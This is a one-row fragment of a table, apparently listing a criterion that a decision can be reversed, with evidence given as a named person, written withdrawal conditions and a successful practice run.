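| Somebody can reverse the decision | A named person, written conditions for withdrawal, and a successful practice run | Both |
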